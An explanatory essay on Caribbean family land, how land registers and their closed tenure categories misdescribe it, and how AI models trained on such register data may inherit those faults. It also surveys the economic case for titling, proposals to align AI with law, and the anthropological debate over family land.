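# When the categories in AI training data do not match how people hold property

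## Family land, the land register and a model trained on the register

Family land is a form of landholding found across much of the Caribbean. The land passes undivided to all the descendants of the person who first acquired it, including those who live elsewhere, and usually nobody updates the legal title as the generations change. Bahamians call it generation property and Guyanese call it children's property. A Global Land Tool Network report on Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent (GLTN, 2025) also gives the name minors' property.

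A land register is a state's official record of land parcels and the rights people hold in them. Registers sort those rights into a few legal categories, such as ownership or leasehold, and family land is rarely one of them. Lalloo and Griffith-Charles, in *Land tenure sustainability*, define family land as land that people inherit from generation to generation without formally registering it as family land.

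Land registers can also serve as training data. *Machine Learning and Property Rights*, a primer from the American think tank New America, lists uses of machine learning in land work that include predicting parcel boundaries from satellite images, estimating property values and scanning registration documents for key terms. A system trained on land records may learn the register's categories and fields but miss the rules people actually follow about who may use, build on, inherit or sell a piece of land.

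Unclear title can delay help after a disaster. Hurricane Melissa destroyed about 30,000 homes in Jamaica, according to *No land, no resilience* (Burgess, 2026). In July 2026, *Land ownership issues continue to slow distribution of modular homes* (Williams, 2026) reported that victims were still waiting for questions of ownership to be settled. Burgess adds that the state's land agency regards "dead lef" land, whose owner died without a will, as a major barrier to putting titles in order, and that family land is pervasive in rural areas.

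### Who holds family land

In *Folk Law and Legal Pluralism in Jamaica*, the anthropologist Jean Besson drew on fieldwork in eight Jamaican communities between 1968 and 1999. Where she found family land, all children and descendants inherited it, through both women and men, regardless of sex, birth order, residence or legitimacy. Under the colonial law of primogeniture, which Jamaica ended only in 1953, land went to legitimate children, with sons before daughters and the eldest son first.

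Family members who move away keep their right to the land. In Aberdeen, a village in the parish of St Elizabeth, Besson recorded a family that traced its land to about sixteen acres that an ancestor acquired around 1845, partly by squatting and partly by purchase. Some of the descendants now live in New York or in Bradford, England. Any of them may come back to live on the land or be buried there; by 1999 the burial ground held at least 23 tombs and cairns. Absent kin also come back to pick fruit. This helps them under state law, which treats picking fruit from economically useful trees as evidence that a person occupies the land.

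Nobody may sell family land alone, because each family member has only a right to use it alongside everyone else. Edith Clarke's pioneering study of Jamaican family land in the 1950s found three principles, which Besson lists as joint inheritance, equal rights of all the family, and inalienability. Lalloo likewise writes in *Titling Family Lands* that family members do not hold shares. A cousin who wanted to sell "her part" would therefore have no part to sell. The anthropologist M. G. Smith described such land as held "without precise personal distribution of rights". Ethnographers broadly agree on these rules but dispute how separate they are from state law.

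Family land is common where people have measured it. Lalloo surveyed four of Tobago's seven parishes and found family land rights on more than 70% of rural parcels and about 40% of parcels in built-up areas. USAID's *Land Tenure Jamaica Profile* (2010) reported that few rural landholders in Jamaica had documents for their rights.

### What a register records

A registered title in Jamaica has a fixed set of parts, which the National Land Agency lists as the current owner's name, the property's location and description, covenants that restrict its use, easements such as a right of way, outstanding mortgages and charges, and caveats, which are warnings that someone else claims an interest. The state guarantees the title, and a person who loses an interest in land through a registrar's mistake may be able to claim compensation.

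Some registers work differently. In deed registration, people deposit copies of the documents by which land changed hands, and a buyer's lawyer must trace those documents back to check that the seller owned the land. In title registration, the entry itself proves ownership. *Land information systems*, part of a glossary by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), calls the official title record definitive, and another FAO glossary notes that ownership passes on registration, whatever the parties signed beforehand. Sir Robert Torrens, the Australian champion of title registration, complained in 1859 that "title by deed can never be demonstrated as an ascertained fact". But title registration makes errors more serious, because a misleading entry is conclusive for most legal purposes, whereas other evidence can outweigh a misleading deed.

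The first entry in a land register comes from adjudication, the final and authoritative determination of existing rights and claims to a piece of land. According to the FAO glossary, adjudication should simply reveal existing rights, but a definitive record is a significant change where matters had been uncertain. Memory can serve as evidence. Jamaica's National Land Agency asks applicants for two declarants, each at least 55 years old, who know the land's history over 40 years. But it also asks for the name, address and tax number of each person who will go on the title, so applicants have to turn an oral history into a short list of people.

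A titling programme, such as the one in Saint Lucia, surveys land, decides who holds it (adjudication) and enters the result in a state register. Adjudication may go parcel by parcel, usually when land is sold (sporadic registration), or area by area (systematic registration). Family land is rarely sold, so sporadic registration rarely reaches it. Baseline studies in Trinidad and Tobago, which Lalloo cites, suggested that fewer than 35% of holdings in the areas sampled had a title that the state recognised. Training data taken from such a register would leave out most holdings.

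Even when land is registered, its entry tends to go out of date. When one generation dies, the next takes possession automatically, usually without a will, a conveyance or administration of the estate. Registering the change would mean paying fees, duty and lawyers, and the family can farm, build and bury its dead on the land without it. The FAO glossary warns that where such costs are too high, people deal in land unofficially and the register loses its value.

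### An invented parcel

This parcel is invented, and simpler than most real ones. The register has one woman's name in the owner field. She died long ago. She had 3 children, and each child and grandchild also had 3, which makes 9 grandchildren and 27 great-grandchildren. Only the great-grandchildren are alive. Five of them live on the land and 22 live elsewhere.

Suppose the law divided the land equally among the children at each death, with no wills and nothing for spouses. Each child of the first holder would have received 1/3, each grandchild 1/3 of that, and each great-grandchild 1/3 again:

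1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27.

By custom, each of the 27 has a right to use the land, but nobody has a fixed share of it.

Dividing the land into 27 equal shares gives much the same result as recognizing 27 equal rights only because the invented family is so regular. If one great-grandchild dies leaving one child and another dies leaving four, division gives the only child 1/27 of the land and each of the four 1/108. Under custom, all five have equal rights, because equality applies across the whole living family regardless of branch. A holder can also sell a share to a stranger, which custom does not allow with a right of use.

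Physically dividing the land is also a poor solution because the shares would be so small. The family parcels in Lalloo's Tobago survey averaged 1.5 acres (about 65,000 square feet), while most privately owned parcels were roughly 5,000 square feet. If the invented parcel were of average size, each 1/27 share would be about 2,420 square feet, less than half an ordinary lot. After one more generation of the same pattern, 81 claimants would have about 800 square feet each.

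### Three different faults

The faults in this entry have different causes and different remedies, so calling them all "bad data" is too vague. We need two terms from computing to distinguish them.

An ontology is the set of kinds of things and relations that a person, a database or a model uses to represent the world. The family's ontology of this parcel includes a founding ancestor, her descendants, a burial ground and a right to return. A schema is the fixed list of things, fields and relations that a database can record. The invented register's schema has four fields, which record the owner's name, the type of holding (which must be one of sole owner, joint tenants, tenants in common or leaseholder), the size of each share, and any mortgages and easements. An ontology mismatch occurs when a fact stated in one ontology has no faithful counterpart in another.

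The dead woman's name is an out-of-date value. It was correct when the registrar wrote it, the field can hold a correct value now, and anyone with a register of deaths could discover the problem. The same fault can occur without an ontology mismatch, for example when a sole owner died last month and left everything to one son. The fault is still serious. FAO's *Registers of rights*, a chapter of *Cadastral surveys and records of rights in land* (1953), advises governments to register only what they can keep current, because "an inaccurate register may well be worse than none at all".

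A conscientious clerk who updates the entry finds the 27 great-grandchildren and must record them as either joint tenants or tenants in common. Joint tenants own the whole together, and when one dies the survivors absorb that person's interest, so the last survivor of the 27 would own everything and the other branches of the family nothing. Tenants in common each have a separate share, which they may sell or leave by will. Neither describes how the family holds the land. The clerk picks tenants in common as the nearer of the two and, because the share field requires a number, enters 1/27 for each great-grandchild. This is a value forced into a closed list, and it was wrong from the day it was entered. No death certificate will reveal the error, so somebody has to ask the family how they hold the land to find it.

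A small change to the register can be enough to fix a forced value. The FAO chapter's list of what a full register should contain gives "village and family land" as examples of a basic tenure, alongside communal and private land. Adding a fifth permitted value for family land to the invented register would let the clerk record the type of holding accurately, provided the share field could then be left empty.

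The schema has no field to record that a great-granddaughter in Bradford may come back and build, be buried beside her grandmother, or pick the breadfruit in the meantime. Omitting these rights leaves no cell wrong or blank, so an inspector could check every value against the facts and find no error. Lalloo found rights of this kind in Tobago, including rights to occupy land regardless of residence and to take fruit, and warned that a register built only for private freehold might not carry them over.

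Registers can include the missing fields. The FAO chapter proposed entries for the name of every member of a landholding group, the nature of each member's right, the person who represents the group in business, and rights in trees that do not belong to the landholder. For families who believe the true ownership still rests with "some long-dead ancestor", it suggested a plain description of the common land, the kinds of right in it, and a list of the people who have them. It also noted that few such complete registers exist.

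The line between a forced value and a missing field depends on the schema. If the form has a box for free notes, the clerk can record the right to return there, although a computer cannot easily sort it. Without that box, the register has no field for the right, and a resourceful clerk may enter it as an easement. This turns the missing field into a forced value, because an easement normally benefits a neighbouring property and does not pass through kinship.

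### From the record to the model

In machine learning, an instance is one data point, often a row in a table; a feature is one attribute across the data, often a column; and a label is the answer recorded in the training data (Ciston, 2025). In supervised learning, the model predicts a label for each instance, and a program compares the prediction with the recorded label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. This repeats until the predictions are accurate enough. Developers then test the model on labelled instances that were not used in training.

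In training data drawn from the register, each row is a parcel. The features might be its area, its district, the number of houses visible from the air and the date of the last entry. The label is the recorded type of holding. A user may want to know something else, such as whose consent a relief agency needs before it puts up a house. The recorded type is then a proxy label, a recorded value that developers use in training in place of what they want to predict.

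A typical classifier gives each permitted class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Training commonly minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the recorded class. If registrars entered 80 of 100 parcels with identical features under sole owner and 20 under tenants in common, the average for those parcels is lowest when the model gives 0.8 to sole owner and 0.2 to tenants in common. This is true even if all 100 are family land. The model learns how often registrars chose each category, and it cannot assign a probability to family land because that is not one of its classes. If the test labels come from the same registrars, the test will not reveal the error.

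A model's input features can contain hints that the labels lack. A plot with five houses, one registered owner and no entry in the register for eighty years suggests family land to a person who knows the district, and a model might find the same pattern useful. But it would still have to output one of the four classes. Aerial images don't settle the matter either, because, as the New America primer points out, the relationship between a parcel and the person occupying it is difficult to document from the sky.

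Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, so it learns its categories from the ways people write about land rather than from a closed list of tenure types. Some of that writing is ethnography, and some is statutes, official forms and guidance for house buyers, in which every parcel has an owner. The invented register has no column for the cousin's right to return, but Besson's article has whole paragraphs about it, and a model trained on that article may have learned it. The model may still not mention that right when a user asks "Who owns this parcel?", because the question uses the register's terms. A developer who further trains the model on register extracts, or has it fill in a form with four boxes, limits it to a closed list.

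The invented parcel leaves two questions open. The first is which of the register's faults a trained model reproduces: the out-of-date value, the forced value, the missing field, or some mixture that depends on the kind of model and its other training data. The second is what should change when it does. People disagree about whether the family should adapt its practice, the registrar should correct the record, the designers should enlarge the schema, or users should learn to question the model differently.

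## The case for making practice fit the record

Some economists would answer that the family should change how it holds land. They think customs like family land made sense when land was cheap and its users knew one another, but they expect holders to want individual, registered rights as land becomes scarce. On this view, a register with only a few categories is ahead of practice rather than wrong about it. In AI research, some scholars similarly argue that models should learn a society's values from its law instead of from surveys or a company's own principles.

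### From scarce land to individual title

The economist Harold Demsetz gave the argument its best-known example in 1967. He had read the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's 1954 study of Indigenous hunters in Labrador. Essential Scholars (2023), writing about the UCLA school of economics, reports that Demsetz thought Leacock had clearly linked the growth of private land rights to the commercial fur trade, but that he knew of no theory explaining the link.

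Demsetz's explanation of private hunting grounds in *The Emergence of Property Rights* offers one argument for making practice fit the record. Leacock had found no evidence of private landholding in Jesuit accounts of the Montagnais people from the 1630s and 1640s. Demsetz reasoned that each hunter's catch left less game for the others, but the loss was too small to be worth controlling. The fur trade then raised the value of furs and led people to hunt far more, which increased this loss. Private hunting grounds became worthwhile once the loss exceeded the cost of setting them up.

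The same reasoning underlies what economists call the evolutionary theory of land rights. Platteau (1996), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Land Rights as Applied to Sub‐Saharan Africa*, described it as the dominant framework among mainstream economists for judging land tenure in developing countries, although he was critical of it. The theory has five steps:

1. Population grows and markets reach the area, so land becomes more valuable.
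2. Vague boundaries and overlapping rights, which mattered little when land was plentiful, now cause disputes.
3. Families and individuals claim more exclusive rights to particular plots.
4. Holders press for formal title, and the state has an incentive to provide it.
5. Holders with secure titles invest more, borrow against their land, and rent or sell it to people who can use it better.

Klaus Deininger and Gershon Feder, in a chapter of Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, explain when it becomes worthwhile to define land rights precisely. Doing so is expensive, so where few people live, it can be cheaper to leave boundaries loose and rely on unwritten rules among neighbours. When land values rise, the vague rights can become worth more than the cost of defining them.

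That cost varies widely. Early donor-funded programmes spent an average of $20 to $60 to register each parcel for the first time, possibly more than some of the land was worth. Ethiopia registered more than 20 million plots for less than $1 each by relying on community participation and measuring plots in the field without drawing maps. A cheap enough method could make title worthwhile even for poor families.

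The theory allows groups to move at different speeds. Mexico let its *ejidos*, or communal landholdings, convert to individual ownership if 75% of members agreed. Fewer than 15% of *ejidos* converted, mostly those near cities. Deininger and Feder take this as a sign that communal land still provides a safety net that other forms of insurance have not replaced.

### Why a title might pay for itself

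In 1988, Feder and colleagues published a formal model of farmers choosing between titled and untitled land. In the model, banks lend only against titled land, and the holder of untitled land faces a given probability of losing it. In equilibrium, titled land costs more, and farmers invest more capital in each unit of it and produce more.

A simpler calculation shows how risk affects the price. Suppose a plot yields *b* dollars at the end of each year and the interest rate is *r*. After each harvest, a holder without title has a probability *q* of losing the plot for good. For someone indifferent to risk, the plot is worth:

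- with title: *b* / *r*
- without title: *b* / (*r* + *q*)

If the plot yields $1,000 a year and both *r* and *q* are 5%, it is worth $20,000 with title and $10,000 without, so the holder would pay up to $10,000 for a title. Society may gain much less, because if the next person would farm the plot equally well, the title only prevents a transfer. Deininger and Feder report a variant of the 1988 model in which holders also pay more for title than it is worth to society.

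Secure title could also change what people do with land. A farmer who expects to keep a plot has more reason to plant trees that take years to bear fruit. An owner who fears that a tenant will claim the land may leave it idle, but with good documents he or she can rent it out, take a job in town and come back later. Sales can fail when a buyer cannot check the seller's right to the land, because the buyer offers a low price and a seller who knows the right is good refuses it.

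Credit is the most famous part of the argument, largely because of the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), he argued that people in developing countries hold assets they cannot use as capital because their countries have weak systems for recording property. In the terms Deininger and Feder quote, registration turns "dead assets" into "live capital". People can live in a house without a title, but a title lets the owner offer the house as security for a loan, because a distant bank can check the title's description without inspecting the house or asking the neighbours.

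In 2002, mortgage debt equaled 58% of GDP in the United States and at most 14% in any Latin American country. The gap fits de Soto's argument, but these countries also differ in income and banking, so it does not show that missing titles are the cause. Critics replied that banks have trouble repossessing and selling cheap houses in poor neighbourhoods. Some owners would also rather go without a loan than risk losing their home.

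Family land is a harder case for de Soto than an undocumented house with one owner. A lender needs to be able to sell the land if the borrower defaults, but custom forbids the sale, so even a perfect record of the family's rights would not make the land good collateral. To get the benefits de Soto describes, the family would have to give up its rule against selling.

### Why the public might want one record

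A small community can often manage without a register. Deininger and Feder cite the Book of Genesis, where Abraham bought land with elders as witnesses. This works when buyer and seller belong to the same community, but a stranger may not know whom to ask or whether to believe the answer.

Title registration lets a stranger rely on the current entry, which the state guarantees. Its ideal, the mirror principle, is that the register exactly reflects the rights people actually hold.

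A short list of categories makes that guarantee easier to give. A buyer who knows what freehold means can apply that knowledge to every freehold parcel in the country. If each family could register its own rules, the buyer would have to study those rules before every purchase, and a court would have to interpret them in every dispute. This is probably the best reason to keep the list short, even though it describes some families badly.

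The state also benefits, because a list of parcels and owners gives it a tax base and helps it plan roads and restrict harmful uses of land. In Thailand, a titling programme provided the basis for collecting more land revenue, which rose from $300 million in 1984 to $1.2 billion in 1995.

Defenders of registration also argue that it protects weaker claimants. Without public enforcement, people have to pay for fences and guards, which the poor may be unable to afford. Women may have no claim that survives a divorce or a husband's death, and a certificate in both spouses' names can give a wife evidence to show a court.

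The argument about women is weaker for Jamaican family land, because daughters already inherit it equally with sons. But a register could still help a cousin in Bradford whose relatives have fenced off the land and deny that she belongs to the family.

All these benefits depend on honest officials and working courts. Deininger and Feder warn that powerful people can use titling to legalise land grabs, or buy untitled land cheaply because they know where the surveyors will go next. Titling can also extinguish rights that nobody records, such as the right to gather firewood or graze animals after the harvest. But they argue that custom is under pressure too. Populations and cities will keep growing, and some chiefs already pocket the money from selling land they were supposed to hold in trust. A fair comparison is therefore between a well-run register and custom under that pressure.

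### Law as a source of training signals

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend and in ways that society can accept. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes aligning AI with democratically endorsed law. Developers cannot rate every possible action in every situation in advance. Legislators have the same difficulty, so they often write standards such as "reasonable", which courts apply to unforeseen circumstances.

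Even rules that look precise can be hard to turn into code. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citation. Nay proposes teaching models the methods lawyers use to interpret rules, as well as the rules themselves.

Nay prefers law to moral philosophy as the main framework because philosophers have not agreed on a theory and have no court to settle disputes between theories. A democracy has accepted procedures for making law, testing it in real cases and revising it. He adds that companies already want to avoid legal liability, which gives them a commercial motive to build systems that obey the law.

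Nay says that law provides "an ontology for alignment". He gives the example of a layperson who asks a biologist to run an experiment while keeping side effects to a reasonable level. The biologist knows far more biology, but the two share the concept of "reasonable", so the layperson can still give a useful instruction. Nay hopes that legal concepts could likewise help people instruct AI systems much more capable than they are.

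Court cases could supply training examples, because a judgment describes a situation, what somebody did, and whether the court found it lawful. If one cousin sold a whole family parcel without asking the others and a judge cancelled the sale, a model could learn from the facts, the sale and the judge's reasons. The register might afterwards show only "tenants in common". Nay would also use statutes as evidence of what citizens value, because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats.

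In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) develop the idea into a research programme. They propose that AI systems follow the legal rules that would bind a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules formally apply to AI. They also suggest adapting methods of legal interpretation to help systems reason about unclear instructions, and using legal relationships, such as the one between an agent and the person they act for, as models for designing reliable systems.

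Developers could add more statutes and judgments to the text a model first learns from, and write legal principles into the specification that people or other models use to grade its answers in later training. After that, they could filter out unlawful actions and test whether the system complies with the law when it carries out tasks. They would also have to choose whose law applies, and Kolt and colleagues suggest using the existing rules for conflicts between jurisdictions. For example, a model advising an heir in Bradford about land in Jamaica should probably not rely on English property law.

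Both works acknowledge gaps between law and what people do or value. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment necessary but not sufficient, because law does not address many moral questions. They also warn that perfect obedience can disrupt practices the public accepts, as when a self-driving car refuses to break the speed limit in a medical emergency. They want systems to follow the purpose of a law as well as its wording, and to refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide. They have no simple answer for laws that merely favour the powerful, because a system free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law.

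Nay concedes that law partly reflects historical political power and that some areas of it change too slowly to express what people now think. His proposal also draws only on US law. He makes much the same case in a later article, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, but directs it at specialised legal and regulatory AI. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach.

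Jamaica's former law of primogeniture shows the appeal and the danger of the idea. The law did change through a public process, but a model that followed it in 1952 would have favoured the eldest son over sisters whom the family regarded as his equals.

Legal alignment also gives less support to the register's categories than it first appears to, because law is much broader than the register. For example, the invented register has no field for Jamaica's legal rule about fruit-picking. A model that learned the law well would know some things about family land that a model trained on register entries could not.

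### Who gains from a clean title?

The invented parcel has five resident heirs and 22 absent ones. If it would sell for $108,000 with a clean title, registering it at the average cost of 6.6% of its value would come to $7,128, or $264 for each heir. That average is across 173 countries in the World Bank's *Doing Business 2008*, as Deininger and Feder report.

If all 27 become tenants in common, sell the land and divide the money equally, each receives $4,000, or $3,736 after the cost of registration. An heir in New York who never planned to return is better off, because custom gave her no way to turn her right into cash. The five residents receive $18,680 between them and have to find new homes.

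The residents could try to buy out the others instead. At $4,000 a share, this would cost them $88,000, or $17,600 each. If they could afford it, they could then mortgage the land or build on it without asking 22 relatives. Otherwise, the title would leave them exposed, because in many common-law countries any co-owner, even a stranger who has bought a single share, can ask a court to divide or sell the property.

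Most of the family is worse off if the register names only one resident as the owner. She gains the whole parcel and her 26 cousins lose their rights. If she then sells to a buyer who knows nothing of the family, the buyer's title may be good even if she got hers by fraud. Deininger and Feder explain that under title registration the original owner in such a case can claim compensation but cannot get the land back. A register can therefore protect an absent cousin only if the officials who made the first entry included her.

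A clean title would help a bank only if it listed everyone with a right to stay on the land. In Uganda, banks lent against titles that did not mention long-standing tenants, then found they could not sell the land when borrowers defaulted. A bank that lent to the sole registered owner of the invented parcel could have the same problem because of the other four residents.

The sale price also leaves out some of what the family loses. A buyer will not pay for a great-granddaughter's right to come home or be buried beside her grandmother, because the buyer does not receive that right. Children born after the sale also get no share of the money. A rise in the price of land after titling can therefore overstate how much better off the family is. Defenders can reply that absent heirs deserve a choice between cash and a right to return, and that those who gain could compensate those who lose, but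 a title does not oblige those who gain to do so.

Researchers can test much of the economic argument. If it is right, holders who receive titles should invest more, borrow more against their land, rent and sell more often, and have fewer disputes than similar holders without titles. Heirs should also pay to register each inheritance, since a title worth its cost should usually be worth keeping up to date. Deininger and Feder themselves found the evidence stronger for investment than for credit. But measuring these effects cannot settle whether an absent heir's claim to $4,000 should outweigh a resident's claim to stay in her home.

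## The case that the record misdescribes practice

In several Jamaican villages where land was very scarce, Besson found that freed slaves bought small plots as legal freeholds and their descendants turned them into shared family land. This is the reverse of the economic theory, in which shared land becomes private property as land grows scarce. The sharing came after the private title, so it can't be a leftover from a time before land had a price.

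In these villages the record did not keep up with changes in practice, which is the best argument for changing the record and not interfering with the family. But ethnographers disagree about what family land is, so they also disagree about how a corrected entry should describe it.

### Clarke, Smith and the two systems

Edith Clarke published an article on land and family in four Jamaican communities in 1953, and a book on three communities, *My Mother Who Fathered Me*, in 1957. She gave the three the pseudonyms Sugartown, Orange Grove and Mocca. A British colonial research council paid for the work, but according to the website Global Social Theory, her research avoided the paternalism of colonial policy and challenged the idea that Black Jamaican families were inferior versions of European ones. Clarke traced the principles of family land to the Ashanti of West Africa, through the slaves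 who came from there.

M. G. Smith drew on Clarke's work and on his own fieldwork in Carriacou, an island in the Grenadines. When he worked there in 1953, just over 6,000 people lived on its thirteen square miles, and he studied 224 households, according to *M.G. Smith on the Isle of Lesbos*, an article about his research. He took his theory from J. S. Furnivall, who had described colonial Burma and Java as places where different peoples traded with each other but otherwise kept to their own religion, language and customs. Smith thought Caribbean societies were "plural" in the same way, and that only the power of a small elite held them together.

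He applied this to property. The elite had businesses, factories and estates, and the poorest group had family land. He described "two highly distinct systems of land tenure", one set by statute and common law and the other by custom. The geographer David Lowenthal took a similar view in 1972. He reported that local authorities blamed family land for waste and soil erosion, but he thought outlawing it would disrupt families, overload the courts and endanger many smallholdings.

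If Smith was right, correcting the register would be fairly simple. Every parcel would belong to one system or the other, and the schema would need one more permitted value.

### What Besson found in eight communities

The eight communities Besson studied had acquired their land in different ways. Accompong Town belongs to maroons, the descendants of people who escaped slavery and fought the British until a treaty of 1739 granted them freedom and 1,500 acres of common land. Every maroon has a right to use the commons, and an elected Colonel and his council allocate it. Zion is at the other extreme, a squatter settlement on parish council land. It had one cottage at the end of 1968 and some 70 households by the mid-1990s, when the government was surveying the land to sell it to the residents.

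In four of the five "free villages" that former slaves founded after emancipation, the Baptist church had plantations divided into lots, which former slaves bought as legal freeholds. The church intended the lots for nuclear families. In the fifth village, Martha Brae, and in Aberdeen, former slaves squatted on the land before the colonial state reclaimed it and sold it to them. Either way, later generations passed the plots to all their descendants. Besson found villagers still turning newly bought land into family land in the 1990s.

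They did this with very little land. In Martha Brae, about 800 people in 170 households lived on roughly 30 acres, or some 7,700 square feet per household, including roads. Refuge had about 400 people on 90 acres, beside a 20,000-acre sugar estate.

Besson traces the custom of giving so many relatives a right to so little land back to slavery, when the law treated slaves as property, with no land and no legal kin. Letting every descendant inherit gives as many people as possible both a family and a place, even though most of them will never live there. In a passage that Bethel quotes in *A Consideration of Customary Land Tenure in The Bahamas*, Besson says that being entitled to the land matters more than using it. Some migrants in London keep small sacks of soil from their family's land. In the village of The Alps, one family cemetery has 34 identifiable tombs and cairns, all for descendants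 of one freed slave.

So far this could fit Smith's theory, but Besson rejected his claim that the two systems were separate. She lists five ways in which custom and state law affect each other:

- The state imposes its own rules on family land, such as taxes and burial regulations. In Martha Brae, burial laws and a shortage of land ended burials in house yards in the early twentieth century.
- Individuals use the law against the rest of the family. Besson calls this "crab antics", after the way crabs in a barrel climb over one another.
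- Other individuals use the law to create, adjust or protect family land.
- Some state rules help the custom by accident, as the rule about picking fruit does.
- Custom changes state law. Besson gives the end of primogeniture in 1953 as an example, along with a Jamaican act of 1976 that abolished the legal status of illegitimacy.

The last of these is the hardest to establish. Jamaican law did move towards the custom, but England had dropped primogeniture from its inheritance law in 1925, so Jamaican legislators had other reasons and models for the change. The first four are easier to observe, and they are enough to challenge Smith's view. A family may pay tax in one cousin's name, leave the title in a dead woman's name, bury its dead by custom and go to court when somebody puts up a fence. A data field that allows only "legal" or "customary" cannot describe that parcel correctly.

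### Where the custom came from

Clarke gave family land an African origin, but other scholars proposed European ones. Sidney Greenfield thought family land in Barbados came from a form of inheritance that English planters had brought. Michael Horowitz traced it in Martinique to Napoleon's code, under which children inherit equally, and Raymond Smith traced Guyana's version to Roman-Dutch law.

Each of these explanations fits its own colony, but Besson objects that none accounts for the whole region, because similar systems grew up under British, French, Dutch and Danish rule. The African explanation has a different problem, because the Ashanti pass land through women only, whereas Caribbean families pass it through both sexes.

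In *History, Culture and Land*, Besson argues that slaves created the system themselves. Planters wanted to avoid the cost of imported food, so they let slaves grow their own on hilly land that was no good for sugar. The slaves sold their surplus, and by 1774 they controlled about a fifth of the currency in Jamaica. The planter and historian Bryan Edwards noted in the late eighteenth century that slaves had their own customs for passing on these plots. Both women and men held plots, which would explain why people later traced descent through both.

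Edwards's observation is good evidence that the custom is older than emancipation, but weaker evidence about where it came from, since people who had grown up with African ideas about kin and land could have been adapting them. Besson leaves room for African influence, so part of the disagreement is about emphasis. Still, the disagreement has lasted. In a book review, Besson (2016) complained that the historian Jenny Jemmott had cited her work as support for West African continuity while setting aside the Ashanti question.

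The origin matters to dataset designers because it suggests what to record. A designer who knew only that family land was labelled Ashanti might record descent through women only. In the invented family, if two of every three children were daughters, 12 of the 27 great-grandchildren would then qualify and the other 15 would be left out of the data. Clarke never proposed this, and her principle of equal rights for the whole family rules it out.

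### Is family land one thing?

Charles Carnegie titled a 1987 chapter *Is family land an institution?* An institution, in this sense, has rules that people could state and an outsider could learn. The alternative is that relatives choose whichever ideas about kinship, law and fairness suit them at the time.

This account of Carnegie's argument relies on Besson, whose early work he criticized. She reports that he accused it of repeating Smith's mistake of treating custom and law as two fixed systems, and that he wanted to study how people move between them. He also defended the African explanation. Another anthropologist, Bill Maurer, says Carnegie stressed how ambiguous family trees can be. If so, there may be no settled list of heirs for a registrar to find, only relatives who disagree about who belongs on it.

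In *Dualism Debunked* (1992), Michaeline Crichlow argued more broadly that scholars had divided Caribbean farming too neatly into plantations and peasants. Smallholders grew export crops as well as food, and many had other jobs. In surveys of Grenada from the late 1970s, more than half of the households earned about half their income away from the farm.

The state also created smallholders. Between 1929 and 1971 the Jamaican government bought 269 properties and divided them into more than 39,000 allotments. The holders could not subdivide or sublet their plots, needed an official's permission to transfer them, and got no title for at least five years. This land was legal, but its holders weren't free to sell it either, so a restriction on sale is a poor test for telling customary land from legal land.

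Crichlow applied the same approach to Saint Lucia in *An alternative approach to family land tenure in the Anglophone Caribbean* (1994). She treated family land as an ordinary part of the smallholder sector, with the usual problems of small plots and debt. She concluded that the distinction between legal and non-legal tenure needed revising. On this view, a woman farming two acres of family land may have more in common with a neighbour who has title to two acres than one would expect from the terms "family land" and "freehold".

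Evidence from Saint Lucia partly supports her. *Do Property Rights Matter for Conservation?* (Walters 2012) compared government land, private estates, private smallholdings and family land. Tenure had some influence, but it did not strongly predict what farmers did or what grew on the land. Smallholders with private land planted more trees, while estates and family land had more natural forest trees. This counts against the economists' argument that secure individual rights change how people use land. But the study looked at trees and farming, and plots used in the same way can have completely different inheritance rules.

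Crichlow's article also put Clarke, Smith and Besson in one camp and herself, Carnegie and Lesley McKay in another, and accused Besson of the "error of treating family land as an institution". Besson (1995) replied in *Consensus in the family land controversy*. According to her later summary, she had been describing the exchange between custom and law since her 1974 doctoral thesis, twenty years before Crichlow's article. She had called the two systems distinct only as sets of ideas, and had said that people mixed them in daily life. Crichlow (1995) answered in the same issue with *Reply to Besson*.

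Besson and her critics seem to agree about the mixing, but they disagree about whether a common set of rules underlies it. Besson thinks one does, and the similar inheritance rules she found in communities with such different histories are good evidence for her view. Crichlow's doubt is harder to answer with more fieldwork of the same kind, because a researcher looking for family land will tend to notice the families who have it and overlook what they share with everyone else.

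Scholars dispute even the basic rule about heirs. Maurer described the landholding families of Barbados and the British Virgin Islands as "potentially restricted", meaning that some descendants might not count. Besson replied that Maurer's own data from the Virgin Islands showed that all descendants counted.

Bethel argues that generation property in the Bahamas is not simply a variant of family land, although it looks similar and Besson includes it in her regional comparison. The villagers Besson studied had too little land, but Bahamian families often hold entire old estates, with room for everyone entitled to live there. The owners include white Bahamians as well as the descendants of slaves, so the custom can't be explained only as a response to slavery. One black Bahamian whom Bethel describes shares land rights on the island of Inagua with his grandmother's first family, who are white.

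Bethel also briefly mentions that people who live on the land can establish "superior rights" to it, whereas in Besson's account of Jamaica, an absent cousin has the same right as a resident.

### A refuge for absent kin

Family land also works as a kind of insurance. Thornburg (2011), in *Market-led Development versus Basic Needs*, studied Saint Lucia after its banana exports collapsed and its government turned to tourism. Hotel workers can lose their jobs in any bad season, and the state's social security was poorly funded. Thornburg argued that family land gave thousands of co-owning heirs somewhere to live or grow food in hard times, and that the government should encourage it for this reason.

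In *Caribbean Family Land*, Olwig (1995) describes family land as a "modern commons". It developed among people already working in a capitalist economy, often far from home, although historians usually associate the spread of capitalism with the end of common land. The land gave these workers a place to return to, and one they could think of as home even if they never returned.

In the earlier example, the sale of the parcel left each absent heir with $3,736. Invested at 5%, that would bring in about $187 a year. Suppose an heir could save $3,000 in rent and food by going home in a bad year. The right to return is then worth more than the money, on average, if she has a bad year more often than once in sixteen years. An heir with no savings might prefer the right even if bad years were rarer, because the help would come when she most needed it.

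But this insurance works only if the heirs don't all need it at once. If each of the 22 absent heirs had a 5% chance of coming home in a given year, the family could expect about one arrival. In a slump that sent 30% of them home, such as a collapse in tourism, six or seven would arrive together on an acre and a half where five relatives already live. Bahamian estates could absorb the arrivals more easily, but many of the people entitled to live on them have jobs in Nassau, perhaps two hundred miles away.

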